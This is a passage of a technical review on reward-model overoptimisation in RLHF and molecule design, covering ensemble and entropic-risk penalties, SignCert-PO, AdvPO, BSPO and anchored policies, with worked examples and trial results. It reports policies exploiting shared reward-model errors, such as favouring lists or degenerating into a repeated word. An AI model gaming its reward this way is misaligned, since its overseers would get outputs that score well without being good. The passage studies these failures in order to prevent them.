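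A Gaussian also can't represent a lopsided distribution, such as the reward for an answer that is probably good but has a small chance of being terrible. The reward model in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses a small network on top of a language model to predict quantiles, the values below which the reward should fall with given probabilities.

| Method | What the developer trains | Cost of scoring one answer |
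|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | K reward models | K passes through a full model |
| Small heads | K heads on one frozen model | One full pass and K small ones |
| LoRA ensemble | K sets of adapters | K passes through the adapted model |
| Bayesian last layer | One linear layer | One full pass and one matrix product |
| Mean and standard deviation | One model with two outputs | One full pass |

*RewardUQ* compared small heads, LoRA ensembles, dropout and the Bayesian layer on RewardBench pairs. The Bayesian layer came first in most settings, but it and the small heads did poorly unless the frozen language model had already been trained as a reward model. The study trained no policies, so it doesn't show whether these uncertainty estimates rise on the answers that optimisation produces.

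### Turning several scores into one

The policy gradient needs a single number for each output. Coste and colleagues tested three ways to combine an ensemble's scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) instead mixes the objective for one trusted reward model with a worst-case objective over a set of alternatives.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three of the rules in the ensemble study from one formula. Let p be the distribution of an output's possible rewards, for example equal weight on each model's score. An imaginary adversary replaces p with another distribution Q to make the average reward as low as possible, but pays β for each nat of KL divergence between Q and p. The effective reward r̃ is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

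r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }

The solution works like the proof for the KL-penalised policy. Let C = E_p[exp(−r/β)] and define Q*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β)/C, which shifts probability towards low rewards. Substituting this into the total gives

E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) = β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log C

Only the first term on the right depends on Q, and it reaches its minimum of zero when Q = Q*. What remains is the effective reward:

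r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

In finance this formula is known as the entropic risk measure, and *Entropic Risk Constrained Soft-Robust Policy Optimization* (2020) had already applied it to uncertainty about a model of the environment. Its value is never above the mean, and β determines how far below the mean it falls:

- **The mean.** When β is very large, any change to p costs the adversary too much, so r̃ approaches the mean.
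- **The minimum.** With K models, r̃ always lies between the lowest score and that score plus β log K. As β approaches zero, r̃ approaches the minimum.
- **The mean minus a variance term.** Expanding the logarithm gives r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β) plus further terms, where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of p. The further terms vanish if p is Gaussian, and the variance rule is then exact with λ = 1/(2β).

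Hahami and colleagues use the same β here as in the policy's KL penalty, so there is no extra setting to tune. They note that the two values could differ, since one controls distance from the reference policy and the other controls caution about the reward.

### When uncertainty raises the reward

A different starting point reverses the sign. The Bayesian reading of the KL-penalised objective treats exp(r/β) as the evidence for an output. If r is uncertain, one can average the evidence over its possible values, which gives an effective reward of

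r̃ = β log E_p[exp(r/β)]

The optimistic formula never scores an output below the mean, so uncertainty makes an output more attractive. This can be useful if people will label the policy's new outputs, because it directs the policy towards outputs whose labels would improve the reward model most. If the reward model is fixed, nobody corrects the scores of overrated outputs, and the formula raises those scores further.

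The rules differ in how they average across the ensemble. In the formula for the optimal policy, each model's score r becomes a factor exp(r/β). The optimistic rule takes the arithmetic average of these factors, the mean score corresponds to their geometric average, and the pessimistic rule takes their harmonic average, which depends most on the smallest factor.

### A worked example

Suppose four reward models score one output 4, 4, 4 and 0, and all score another 2.5. The mean prefers the first output, by 3 to 2.5. For β = 1, the pessimistic formula gives the first output

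−log((3e⁻⁴ + 1)/4) = 1.33

so it prefers the second. The adversary has raised the weight of the dissenting model from 25 to 95 per cent. The scores have a sample variance of 4, so the variance rule gives 3 − 4/2 = 1. Coste and colleagues divide by K instead of K − 1 when they compute the variance, which would make it 3 and the result 1.5.

The table shows the first output's effective reward for three values of β. The second output gets 2.5 under every rule, because its scores don't vary.

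| β | Mean | Pessimistic formula | Variance rule | Minimum | Optimistic formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 2.84 | 2.80 | 0 | 3.14 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0 | 3.72 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 0.35 | −5.00 | 0 | 3.93 |

The pessimistic formula ranks the second output above the first only when β is below about 3.5. At β = 0.25, the variance rule gives −5, which no weighted average of the four scores could produce, since none of them is below 0. The approximation fails because the scores' standard deviation of 2 is large compared with β.

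The variance rule also penalizes unusually high and unusually low scores equally. If the four scores were 1, 1, 1 and 5, the mean would be 2 and the sample variance again 4. At β = 1, the variance rule would give 0, which is below every score, while the pessimistic formula would give 1.28. The higher value seems more sensible if the fourth model has overrated an ordinary output.

### What the penalty can't correct

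A small ensemble gives only a rough estimate of the variance. For K independent Gaussian scores, the relative standard error of the sample variance is √(2/(K − 1)), or 71 per cent for five models. Reducing this to 20 per cent would take 51 models. With five models, about 9 per cent of outputs would have a sample variance less than a quarter of the true one, and so less than a quarter of the intended penalty. The ensemble is fixed during training, so these outputs keep their small penalties and the policy can learn to favour them.

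The pessimistic formula has a similar weakness. Its estimate from a finite ensemble is too high on average, because a small ensemble may not include the low rewards that should reduce the result most. Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, although the example shows that its penalty can be far too large when β is small.

Using λ = 1/(2β) also requires the ensemble's spread to match the real uncertainty. If the standard deviation is half what it should be, the variance penalty is a quarter of the right size. Tuning λ can correct a scale error that is the same everywhere, but not one that grows as the policy moves away from the data.

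Even a perfect penalty addresses only bias in the reward. In the earlier two-answer toy policy, a penalty of 0.9 on the overrated wrong answer would reduce its score from 1.4 to 0.5. The gradient at p = 0.5 would then change from −0.10 to +0.125, which has the correct sign. But the penalty wouldn't help a group that contains only wrong answers, because they would all still have the same score.

A penalty can also create a flat objective. Suppose a rare, excellent answer scores 3 with an uncertainty penalty of 2, and ordinary answers score 1 with no penalty. After the subtraction, all of them score 1, so training no longer favors the better answer. More samples wouldn't help, but labels for the rare answer could reduce the uncertainty and restore the difference.

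## Trials of uncertainty penalties

An uncertainty penalty can help only if the estimated uncertainty is high where the reward model is wrong. Researchers can check this directly when they know the true errors. They can also train policies with and without a penalty and compare the results.

### How well the estimates track error

In simulated robot control, a physics program can compute the true outcome of any action, so a learned simulator's errors are easy to measure. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) used these errors to compare the penalties in MOPO and similar methods. They trained ensembles of learned simulators on one set of recordings, then tested them on recordings of other policies in the same environment. At each step, they compared the penalty with the squared error in the predicted next state.

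A further test resembled training more closely. The researchers trained policies inside the learned simulators without a penalty, selected the five whose returns the simulators overestimated most, and replayed their actions in the physics program. The table shows the rank correlation between penalty and error, which is 1 if larger penalties always go with larger errors. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner and Hopper is a single hopping leg.

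| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other recordings | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other recordings | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest disagreement between two models | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

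The ensemble's standard deviation, which combines the models' disagreement with the spread each predicts, did best in all four tests. But when the policies had learned to exploit the simulator, which is when a penalty matters most, its correlation with the error fell from 0.82 to 0.61 on HalfCheetah, though it didn't fall on Hopper. The ordinary linear correlations for the three better penalties were lower, between 0.41 and 0.64. This matters because training subtracts the penalty from the reward, so the penalty's size has to be right as well as its order.

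For language models, no program can supply the true score of an answer. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) measured only how much the scores of ten identically configured reward models differed. On answers from RewardBench, the sample variance of the ten scores ranged from 3 to 14, with a mean above 4. The gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers also varied from model to model, so the models' arbitrary zero points don't fully explain the differences.

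The ten reward models were ten linear heads on one frozen 2-billion-parameter network, so their disagreement does not reflect any error in the network they share. Part of the disagreement may also be left over from the heads' random starting weights and have nothing to do with the data. The heads trained for 2,060 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, which lets each weight move by about 0.02 at most, and random starting weights in a layer of this size are usually about that large. The study shows that such reward models disagree, but it does not show that they disagree more where they are wrong.

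*RewardUQ* comes closer to testing this, because it compares uncertainty estimates with known preferences. Each answer gets an interval, its score plus or minus a multiple of u. The reward model counts as confident about a pair if the two intervals don't overlap. Ideally, it is confident about the pairs it ranks correctly and unconfident about the others. If T pairs are ranked correctly and F wrongly, and the model is confident about CT of the correct ones and CF of the wrong ones, the study's ranking score is

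CT/(T + 0.2F) − CF/(F + 0.2T)

Suppose a reward model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly, and is confident about 40 of those 80 and 4 of the 20 it ranks incorrectly. Its ranking score is 0.37. If its uncertainty intervals had zero width, it would be confident about every pair and its score would rise to 0.40. The ranking score can therefore favour a model with no uncertainty estimate over one with a fairly informative estimate. The researchers limited this problem by setting calibration thresholds when they chose each method's settings.

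Most methods were reasonably well calibrated. The predicted preference probabilities typically differed from the observed frequencies by less than 0.10 on average, and the observed frequencies fell outside the predicted bounds by less than 0.04. Wide intervals make a low error on the bounds easy to achieve, since a model that always gave a range from 0 to 1 would have no error. The size and earlier training of the language model mattered more than the choice of method. Larger models ranked more pairs correctly, but their confident mistakes declined more slowly, so added size improved the ranking score less and less.

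Because the study trained no policies, it leaves open whether these estimates would track error less well under optimisation, as they did on HalfCheetah.

### Ensembles in policy training

Coste, Anwar and colleagues ran the first systematic trial of ensemble penalties against overoptimisation in language models. They used the gold-model design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a policy of about 1.4 billion parameters and ensembles of five smaller proxies. They compared a single proxy's score with the ensemble's minimum score and with its mean score minus a variance penalty.

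They also repeated the experiments after flipping 25 per cent of the training labels, because human labellers make mistakes and disagree. Even if one answer is always better, a reward model fitted to such labels should predict that it wins only 75 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that is a score gap of log 3, or 1.1 points. Noise therefore shrinks the score gaps between better and worse answers, which errors can then outweigh more easily. An ensemble can't detect all of this damage, since its members learn from the same flipped labels.

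With best-of-n sampling, the two cautious rules almost eliminated overoptimisation, with and without label noise, and improved the gold score by up to 70 per cent. With PPO, they always reduced overoptimisation and gave better results than a single reward model, but they needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it, which they then did without lowering the gold score. A plausible reason is that PPO, unlike best-of-n, can keep moving towards any answer that all five proxy reward models score too highly.

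Banerjee and colleagues multiplied each output's KL penalty by the variance of its score across an ensemble of ten reward heads, rather than using the variance to lower the reward. This let the policy move further where the heads agreed. They trained 80 GPT-2 policies with this method and 80 with ordinary PPO, then scored them with a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model. The average rewards were 0.34 and 0.31, a difference that could easily be chance. But only 5 per cent of the variance-aware policies did worse than the initial policy, compared with 29 per cent of the ordinary ones.

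The method therefore made poor outcomes rarer without clearly improving the average. Part of this effect may come simply from a stronger KL penalty. The ordinary runs used a coefficient of 1, while the variances in the earlier test were mostly above 3. A fairer comparison would give the ordinary runs a uniform penalty of the same average strength.

### Errors that all members share

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found that ensembles did better than single reward models, both for choosing among sampled answers and for reinforcement learning, but didn't stop policies from exploiting errors that all the members shared. For example, policies trained to give helpful replies began to format more of their answers as lists. The reward models had all learned to favour this format, so comparing their scores didn't reveal the error.

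Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they differed only in preference training. Pretraining determines which features a language model's hidden states make easy to use. Reward models built on the same pretrained network therefore tend to learn the same shortcuts, such as relying on a phrase that happens to occur in many preferred answers. A network pretrained with another random seed may represent that phrase differently, so a reward model built on it is less likely to make the same mistake.

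An ensemble of reward models misses more bad answers when its members make the same errors. As a simplified example, suppose there are 10,000 kinds of bad answer, and each of five reward models overrates any given kind with probability 0.2. If their errors are independent, all five overrate the same kind with probability 0.2⁵, so the ensemble doesn't penalise about three kinds. If the errors all come from the shared network, it doesn't penalise about 2,000. Real ensembles are between these two cases. Even three kinds may be enough for a policy to exploit, because reinforcement learning trains it towards whatever the ensemble still overrates.

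New pretraining seeds wouldn't help if the preference for lists came from the labellers.

### Two alternatives to ensembles

AdvPO, which Zhang, Ton and colleagues proposed in 2024, needs only one reward model. It uses the hidden states of the training pairs to define a region of plausible weights for the scoring layer, much as the Bayesian last layer does. The policy is then trained to maximize its average score relative to a set of reference answers, under the weights in this region that make that relative score lowest. Because AdvPO uses one set of weights for all the policy's answers, rather than the worst weights for each, it is less pessimistic than a penalty on each answer. It requires the hidden states of the reward model's training data, which a developer using someone else's reward model may not have.

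BSPO, which Dai and colleagues published in 2025, restricts the policy to text similar to the reward model's training data. It estimates how likely each next token would be in that data. If the probability is below a threshold, the token counts as unsupported, and the value function gives it a low value. Tokens above the threshold incur no penalty, however unlikely the complete answer is. With a threshold of 0.0001, a summary of 53 tokens, each with a probability of 0.001, would be allowed even though its overall probability is 10⁻¹⁵⁹, but a single token with a probability of 0.00001 would be penalized. BSPO therefore does not penalize gradual drift as a KL penalty does, but it can also block a good answer because of one unusual word.

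### The sign-preservation radius

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes SignCert-PO, which identifies outputs whose advantage could easily have the wrong sign, as in the earlier group with one overrated output. For each output, the method calculates how much the reward model would have to change to reverse the sign.

The answer is simple if only the weights of the scoring layer can change. The score is wᵀh + b, where h is the output's hidden state, w the weights and b a constant. Let h̄ be the average hidden state of the group. Subtracting the group's mean score removes b, so the advantage is

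A = wᵀ(h − h̄)

If the weights change by δ, the advantage changes by δᵀ(h − h̄). The size of this change is at most ‖δ‖ · ‖h − h̄‖, and it reaches that limit when δ points along h − h̄. The sign therefore can't flip until the length of δ reaches

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

This is the sign-preservation radius. It is small when an output's score is close to the group mean, or when its hidden state is unusual for the group but its score isn't correspondingly extreme.

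SignCert-PO assumes that the weights could be wrong by any change of length up to ε. For an output with a positive advantage, it uses the lowest advantage that such a change could produce, and for one with a negative advantage, the highest. In both cases the result is A(1 − ε/Δ), so the policy gradient for a group of K outputs becomes

Σ (1 − ε/Δⱼ) · Aⱼ · ∇log π(yⱼ)

Here is an invented group with ε = 0.5:

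| Output | Advantage A | Distance from group mean | Radius Δ | Advantage used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2.0 | 1.0 | 2.00 | +1.5 |
| B | +1.0 | 4.0 | 0.25 | −1.0 |
| C | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | −0.5 |
| D | −2.0 | 4.0 | 0.50 | 0.0 |

Output D has no effect on the update because its radius is exactly ε. B's radius is smaller than ε, so its weight is negative and its advantage changes sign. The update therefore makes B less likely, even though the reward model scored it above average. The method keeps negative weights instead of setting them to zero. It chooses ε separately for each batch so that a set share q of the outputs has a radius below ε. At q = 0.4, the advantages of 40 per cent of the outputs change sign.

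A standard uncertainty penalty lowers the reward of every uncertain output. SignCert-PO lowers positive advantages and raises negative ones, so it doesn't generally steer the policy away from uncertain outputs. It also works against the effect of dividing by a group's standard deviation. SignCert-PO builds on Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that leaves out this division.

### Why one shared penalty isn't enough

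The paper contrasts this with a more common approach, in which an adversary chooses a single change δ for all outputs to lower the policy's average score. If m is the average hidden state of the policy's outputs, the average score changes by δᵀm. A δ of length ε can lower the average score by at most ε‖m‖, so this approach subtracts ε‖m‖ from the objective.

Differentiating this penalty shows what it does to a single output. By the identity behind the policy gradient, it is equivalent to reducing each output's reward by

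ε · mᵀh / ‖m‖

The shared penalty on an output depends only on how far its hidden state extends in the direction of m, not on the output's advantage or how easily that advantage could change sign. Suppose m = (3, 0, 0), w = (0, 1, 0), and two outputs in a group with mean m have hidden states (3, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 4). Both have an advantage of 1, but their radii are 1 and 0.24. The shared penalty subtracts 3ε from both, so it doesn't change how they compare.

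Applying a shared adversary to the advantages doesn't solve the problem. The advantages in a group sum to zero whatever the weights are, so the adversary can't lower their sum. SignCert-PO avoids this by allowing a different weight change for each output. This is very cautious, because no single reward model could be wrong in all of these ways at once.

The argument doesn't apply to all earlier penalties. An ensemble's standard deviation varies between outputs, so it can separate reliable scores from unreliable ones as long as the members make different errors. AdvPO uses a shared adversary, but that adversary takes the training data into account.

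SignCert-PO doesn't use the training data, so it can't distinguish familiar directions from unfamiliar ones. In the earlier example with accuracy and length, the Bayesian layer assigned far more uncertainty to an answer with length alone than to one with both. Ordinary distance from zero reverses that order, since it is 1.00 for the answer with length alone and 1.41 for the one with both. The researchers show that replacing ordinary distance with the Bayesian one would give the same formula with a different radius, but this would again require the training data.

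Perturbing only the scoring layer is also a simplification, and it always makes the radius at least as large as a first-order estimate that allows for changes to the whole reward model. To test whether the ranking of outputs by radius still holds, the researchers added noise to all the weights of a 1-billion-parameter reward model. The rank correlation between an output's radius and how often its sign stayed the same was 0.72. The sign also matched the gold model's more often for outputs with a larger radius, which matters more for training.

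### Results

The researchers tested SignCert-PO with Pythia and Qwen2.5 models on Reddit summaries and on AlpacaFarm instructions. In most settings the proxy had the same size as the policy. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model acted as the gold model for the smaller policies, and GPT-4.1 Nano did so for the larger ones. The ensemble had three members. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer, in per cent:

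| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Dr.GRPO, no uncertainty penalty | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble penalty | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | **78.3** | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
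| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | **60.0** | 66.0 | **72.0** | **91.2** | **48.6** | **50.8** |

SignCert-PO came first in five of the six settings, but its lead varied greatly. With Pythia 1B, it reached 60.0 per cent, compared with 21.0 for Dr.GRPO. With Qwen 3B on summaries, it led AdvPO by 1.2 points. The exception was Qwen 1.5B on summaries, where BSPO won by more than 12 points and Dr.GRPO also did slightly better than SignCert-PO. In a further single run with a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, SignCert-PO reached 89.0 per cent and Dr.GRPO 87.3.

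The ensemble did worse than Dr.GRPO on all four summary tasks, and with Pythia 1B it did worse than no reinforcement learning at all. This result contrasts sharply with that of Coste and colleagues, who used five members instead of three, as well as different tasks and a different training algorithm. The ensemble's members were smaller than the single reward model, but replacing them with three full-sized ones gave 5.9 per cent, so size doesn't explain the failure. One summary from the ensemble run degenerated into the word "help" repeated. That would fit an error shared by all the members, although one example can't establish this.

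### Reward-model accuracy and tuning

During the Dr.GRPO run with Pythia 1B, the proxy's agreement with the gold model on pairs of the policy's own outputs fell towards 50 per cent, the level of random guessing. Under SignCert-PO it stayed around 60 per cent. Both runs used the same proxy reward model, so the difference came from the outputs each policy produced.

The next table gives this accuracy, averaged over training, next to the final win rate on summaries. All figures are percentages.

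| Setting | Pythia 1B accuracy | Pythia 1B win rate | Qwen 1.5B accuracy | Qwen 1.5B win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr.GRPO | 52.9 | 21.0 | 65.8 | 66.9 |
| SignCert-PO, q = 0.1 | 60.6 | 20.3 | 67.1 | 66.0 |
| SignCert-PO, q = 0.25 | 62.0 | 42.8 | 69.2 | 64.1 |
| SignCert-PO, q = 0.4 | 62.8 | 60.0 | 71.0 | 60.1 |
| SignCert-PO, q = 0.5 | 64.6 | 53.4 | 71.7 | 53.6 |

Accuracy rose with q for both policies, but the win rate didn't reliably rise with it. For Pythia 1B, q = 0.1 raised accuracy by almost 8 points and left the win rate unchanged. For Qwen 1.5B, every increase in q made the policy worse. A policy can stay where its reward model is accurate by giving up improvements, so high accuracy during training doesn't reliably indicate success. The best q was 0.4 for one policy and 0.1 for the other, and a developer could not easily have found these values without a gold model.

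SignCert-PO doesn't replace the KL penalty. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.001, the gold reward collapsed under both Dr.GRPO and SignCert-PO. At 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO gave better results than Dr.GRPO. A Euclidean limit on the scoring layer's error offers little protection once the policy reaches outputs where the whole reward model is wrong.

Much of SignCert-PO's 39-point lead over Dr.GRPO with Pythia 1B comes from measuring at the end of training. The Dr.GRPO policy peaked at 55.8 per cent before declining to 21.0, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1, so stopping each run at its peak would reduce the lead to about 6 points. Finding the peak requires a measure of true quality, but the researchers already used one to choose every method's settings. SignCert-PO still has the advantage of staying close to its peak without being stopped early.

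Another test suggests that the method works mostly by weakening or reversing small advantages. When the researchers ignored the hidden states and set the weights from |A| alone, the Pythia 1B policy reached 54.3 per cent, which accounts for about 85 per cent of the gain over Dr.GRPO. The distance from the group mean, which distinguishes the radius from a simple threshold on the advantage, added the remaining 5.7 points.

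More preference data helped even more than the penalty. With about five times as many labelled pairs, Dr.GRPO's win rate reached 63.3 per cent with Pythia 1B and rose from 66.9 to 94.5 per cent with Qwen 1.5B. The gold model supplied these labels cheaply, but human labels would be expensive, so the penalty may be most useful when data is scarce. With 20 times as many pairs and Pythia 1B, Dr.GRPO reached 64.1 per cent, compared with 56.1 per cent for the best version of SignCert-PO. The researchers attribute the poor results at this size to overfitting in the reward model.

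Retraining the reward model was also competitive with the penalty. Dr.GRPO reached 57.6 per cent with Pythia 1B when combined with the off-policy correction that reweights old comparisons. SignCert-PO reached 62.3 per cent with the same correction, only slightly more than without it. Each result with the correction came from a single run.

### How much weight the comparison can bear

The researchers chose each method's settings by win rate under the gold model, on the same prompts as the final results. This favours methods with more settings to try. With 512 prompts, a win rate near 60 per cent has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If six settings were equally good and their errors independent, the highest-scoring one would appear about 2.7 points better than it was. Averaging over three seeds would reduce this to about 1.6 points.

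Selection can't explain the large gains with Pythia 1B, but it could account for the narrow leads elsewhere. For the two larger sizes, the researchers also tried several values of q for SignCert-PO but only one KL coefficient for Dr.GRPO. They wrote their own versions of AdvPO and BSPO because they found no public code, and several results for the competing methods come from a single run.

The result for Pythia 1B also held with two other judges. With GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge, SignCert-PO's summaries beat the references in 78.5 per cent of cases, against 28.6 per cent for Dr.GRPO's. With Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter model unrelated to the proxies and the gold models, the figures were 43.7 and 13.3 per cent, and all five trained methods ranked in the same order as with the original judge. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on a single judge, though the win rates against the references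 vary, and with Gemma SignCert-PO's summaries lost more often than they won.

No people judged the outputs in this trial, and the largest policy had 6.9 billion parameters. SignCert-PO's gains were largest with the smallest reward model, which also lost accuracy fastest during training. If larger reward models stay accurate for longer, the benefit may shrink at the sizes that companies use. But companies also optimise for longer and on more varied tasks, which could cause larger reward models to lose accuracy too.

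## Trials of domain knowledge in molecule design and driving

An uncertainty penalty draws only on the reward model and its training data. Chemists and traffic engineers know things that the data may not contain, such as how many bonds a carbon atom can form or when a driver must give way. A domain prior is knowledge of this kind built into training. Developers can build it in by keeping the policy close to a model of known valid outputs, by adding rules or extra objectives to the reward, or by designing the reward model's inputs or structure so that it can't make certain mistakes.

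Most of the trials below come from drug design, where distribution shift is hard to avoid. Elton, Boukouvalas and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning for molecular design*, cite estimates of between 10²³ and 10⁶⁰ possible drug-like compounds, while chemists have made only about 10⁸ compounds of any kind. Many systems write molecules in SMILES, which represents a molecule as a line of text. A row of Cs, for example, is a chain of carbon atoms. A policy can then generate a molecule token by token, as a language model generates a sentence.

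### A policy anchored to known molecules

Olivecrona, Blaschke and colleagues (2017) introduced an influential way of anchoring the policy in *Molecular De-Novo Design through Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They first trained a network on 1.5 million molecules from ChEMBL, a database of bioactive compounds. Of the strings it generated, 94 per cent were valid molecules, and 90 per cent of those were new. This network is the reference policy π₀, and the policy starts as a copy of it. Each output y gets a score S(y) between −1 and 1, which sets a target for its log probability:

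log P_target(y) = log π₀(y) + σ · S(y)

Here σ sets the influence of the score. At each step, the policy generates 128 strings, and training reduces the squared difference between log π(y) and the target.

Taking exponentials gives π₀(y) · exp(σS(y)), which is the KL-penalised optimum with β = 1/σ, apart from the normalising constant Z. The gradients match too. If the algorithm treats the sampled strings as fixed, the expected gradient of the squared difference is

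2E[(log π(y) − log π₀(y) − σS(y)) ∇log π(y)] = −2σ · ∇{E[S] − (1/σ) · KL(π ‖ π₀)}

Reducing the loss therefore raises the KL-penalised objective. Leaving out Z doesn't change the expected gradient, because a constant drops out just as a baseline does. Olivecrona and colleagues instead described the method as REINFORCE with an unusual reward.

Their first test was to generate molecules without sulphur. A valid sulphur-free molecule scored 1, an invalid string 0 and a molecule with sulphur −1. They trained each method for 1,000 steps with three random seeds. The last three columns of the table are averages over the sulphur-free molecules.

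| Method | Valid | Without sulphur | Molecular weight | Rotatable bonds | Aromatic rings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 94% | 66% | 371 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| REINFORCE, score alone | 98% | 98% | 585 | 30.0 | 0.6 |
| REINFORCE, log π₀ added to the reward | 98% | 92% | 232 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Target for each token | 95% | 92% | 372 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Target for the whole molecule | 95% | 98% | 367 | 5.4 | 2.3 |

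Plain REINFORCE learned to generate long strings made mostly of Cs, which are valid and sulphur-free but useless. Adding the reference policy's log-probability, log π₀, to the reward stopped this because the reference policy rarely generates such strings, but the trained policy then produced small, simple molecules. Only the method that set a target for the whole molecule removed nearly all the sulphur while leaving the other properties almost unchanged.

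The third method failed because it lacks the KL penalty's −log π(y) term, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many outputs. Without this term, the best policy always writes the one string with the highest total. Short strings have an advantage because every extra token multiplies a string's probability by a number below one.

With σ = 2, the exact optimum would multiply the ratio of sulphur-free to sulphur-containing molecules by e⁴, or about 55. This would raise the sulphur-free share from 66 to 99 per cent, so the 98 per cent in the last row is close to the theoretical limit.

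The scoring rule made no errors in this test, since a carbon chain contains no sulphur. The test therefore shows that a prior can supply requirements the score leaves out, but not that it can correct a learned score. A later experiment used a learned score, from a classifier that predicted activity at the dopamine receptor DRD2. The researchers removed all known active molecules from the reference policy's training data. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of predicted actives from 2 to 96 per cent.

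Some of these predictions were right. The policy generated 7 per cent of a test set of molecules that laboratories had already confirmed were active. Neither the classifier nor the reference policy had trained on this set. Its molecules made up 1.5 per cent of the policy's output, about 300 times their share under the reference policy. The study didn't test the rest of the output, so the true success rate could be far below 96 per cent.

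### What the anchor costs

A prior can also exclude good outputs that are unlike any known ones. Olivecrona and colleagues measured this effect with the painkiller celecoxib. They rewarded similarity to celecoxib, using σ = 15, and after 200 steps the policy was producing mostly celecoxib. They then retrained the reference policy without the 1,804 molecules most similar to celecoxib. The drug's log probability fell from −12.7 to −19.2, which means its probability fell by a factor of about 700.

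With the new reference policy, reinforcement learning took 400 steps to find celecoxib. After 1,000 steps, the drug made up only about a third of the outputs. Another third was a version without one methyl group, which had a similarity of 0.87 and a lower score of 0.74. However, the reference policy considered this version e⁴, or about 55, times more likely. The two targets were therefore nearly equal:

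- celecoxib: −19.2 + 15 × 1 = −4.2
- the version without the methyl group: −15.2 + 15 × 0.74 = −4.1

If one output is f times rarer than another under the reference policy, its score must be (log f)/σ higher to reach the same target. For f = 700, the difference is 0.44 points at σ = 15 and 0.94 at σ = 7 (the σ used in the DRD2 experiment). At σ = 2 it would be 3.3, which is impossible because scores between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2.

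Raising σ reduces this problem, and it helped in another celecoxib experiment where the policy had converged on molecules less similar to the target. But a higher σ also weakens the KL penalty, so rare molecules that the predictor overrates become more common too. The celecoxib score was also unusually helpful because it was exact everywhere and rose gradually as molecules came to resemble the target. A learned predictor may be least accurate on molecules unlike its training data.

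The anchor protects against bad predictions only if the predictor is accurate on molecules like those from the reference policy. But the reference policy may learn from over a million molecules and the predictor from only a few hundred.

### Checking a predictor against its twins

In *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) tested whether optimisation exploits the errors of one particular predictor. They used three small ChEMBL datasets, each for a different protein target, and split each in half. They trained one predictor on the first half to supply the score for optimisation, a second on the same half with a different random seed, and a third on the other half. All were random forests, which are collections of decision trees, and the score was the share of trees that predicted activity.

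A molecule that is really active should score well with all three predictors. During optimisation with three different search algorithms, however, the score used for training rose while the two control scores lagged behind and sometimes fell. A gap between the first two predictors suggests features peculiar to one trained model, while a gap between the first and third can also come from chance patterns in the training data. Renz and colleagues suggested stopping when the control scores stop rising. This method uses disagreement between models to decide when to stop, rather than subtracting it from the reward, but it sets aside data that could have improved the main predictor.

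Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) questioned this interpretation in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*. The datasets held only 667 to 842 molecules each, with between 40 and 140 actives, so the predictors might disagree about ordinary molecules too. To check, the researchers held out a tenth of each dataset from training and added close chemical relatives of those molecules. On the data for one target, EGFR, the main predictor gave its top-rated molecules scores between 0.5 and 0.6, while the predictor trained on the other half scored them below 0.2.

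Selecting molecules for high scores can produce such a gap between two predictors' scores even without distribution shift. Suppose each score is the true activity plus an independent error, and activity and error have equal variance. Molecules that score 2 points above the mean with one predictor will then score, on average, only 1 point above it with the other.

Langevin and colleagues used the held-out molecules to estimate which control scores to expect at each stage of optimisation. The observed control scores did not fall below the expected range. They also built two tasks on which the predictors agreed better from the start, and the failure did not appear in either.

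Their result weakens the original evidence but doesn't show that optimisation was harmless. They acknowledged that the algorithms might still exploit errors, and that many of the generated molecules were unstable, impossible to make or full of very unusual fragments. Held-out molecules also can't show what to expect at scores above the highest they received. The two explanations have different remedies. If the predictors already disagree on familiar molecules, better data may help more than a tighter anchor.

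### Adding rules to a docking score

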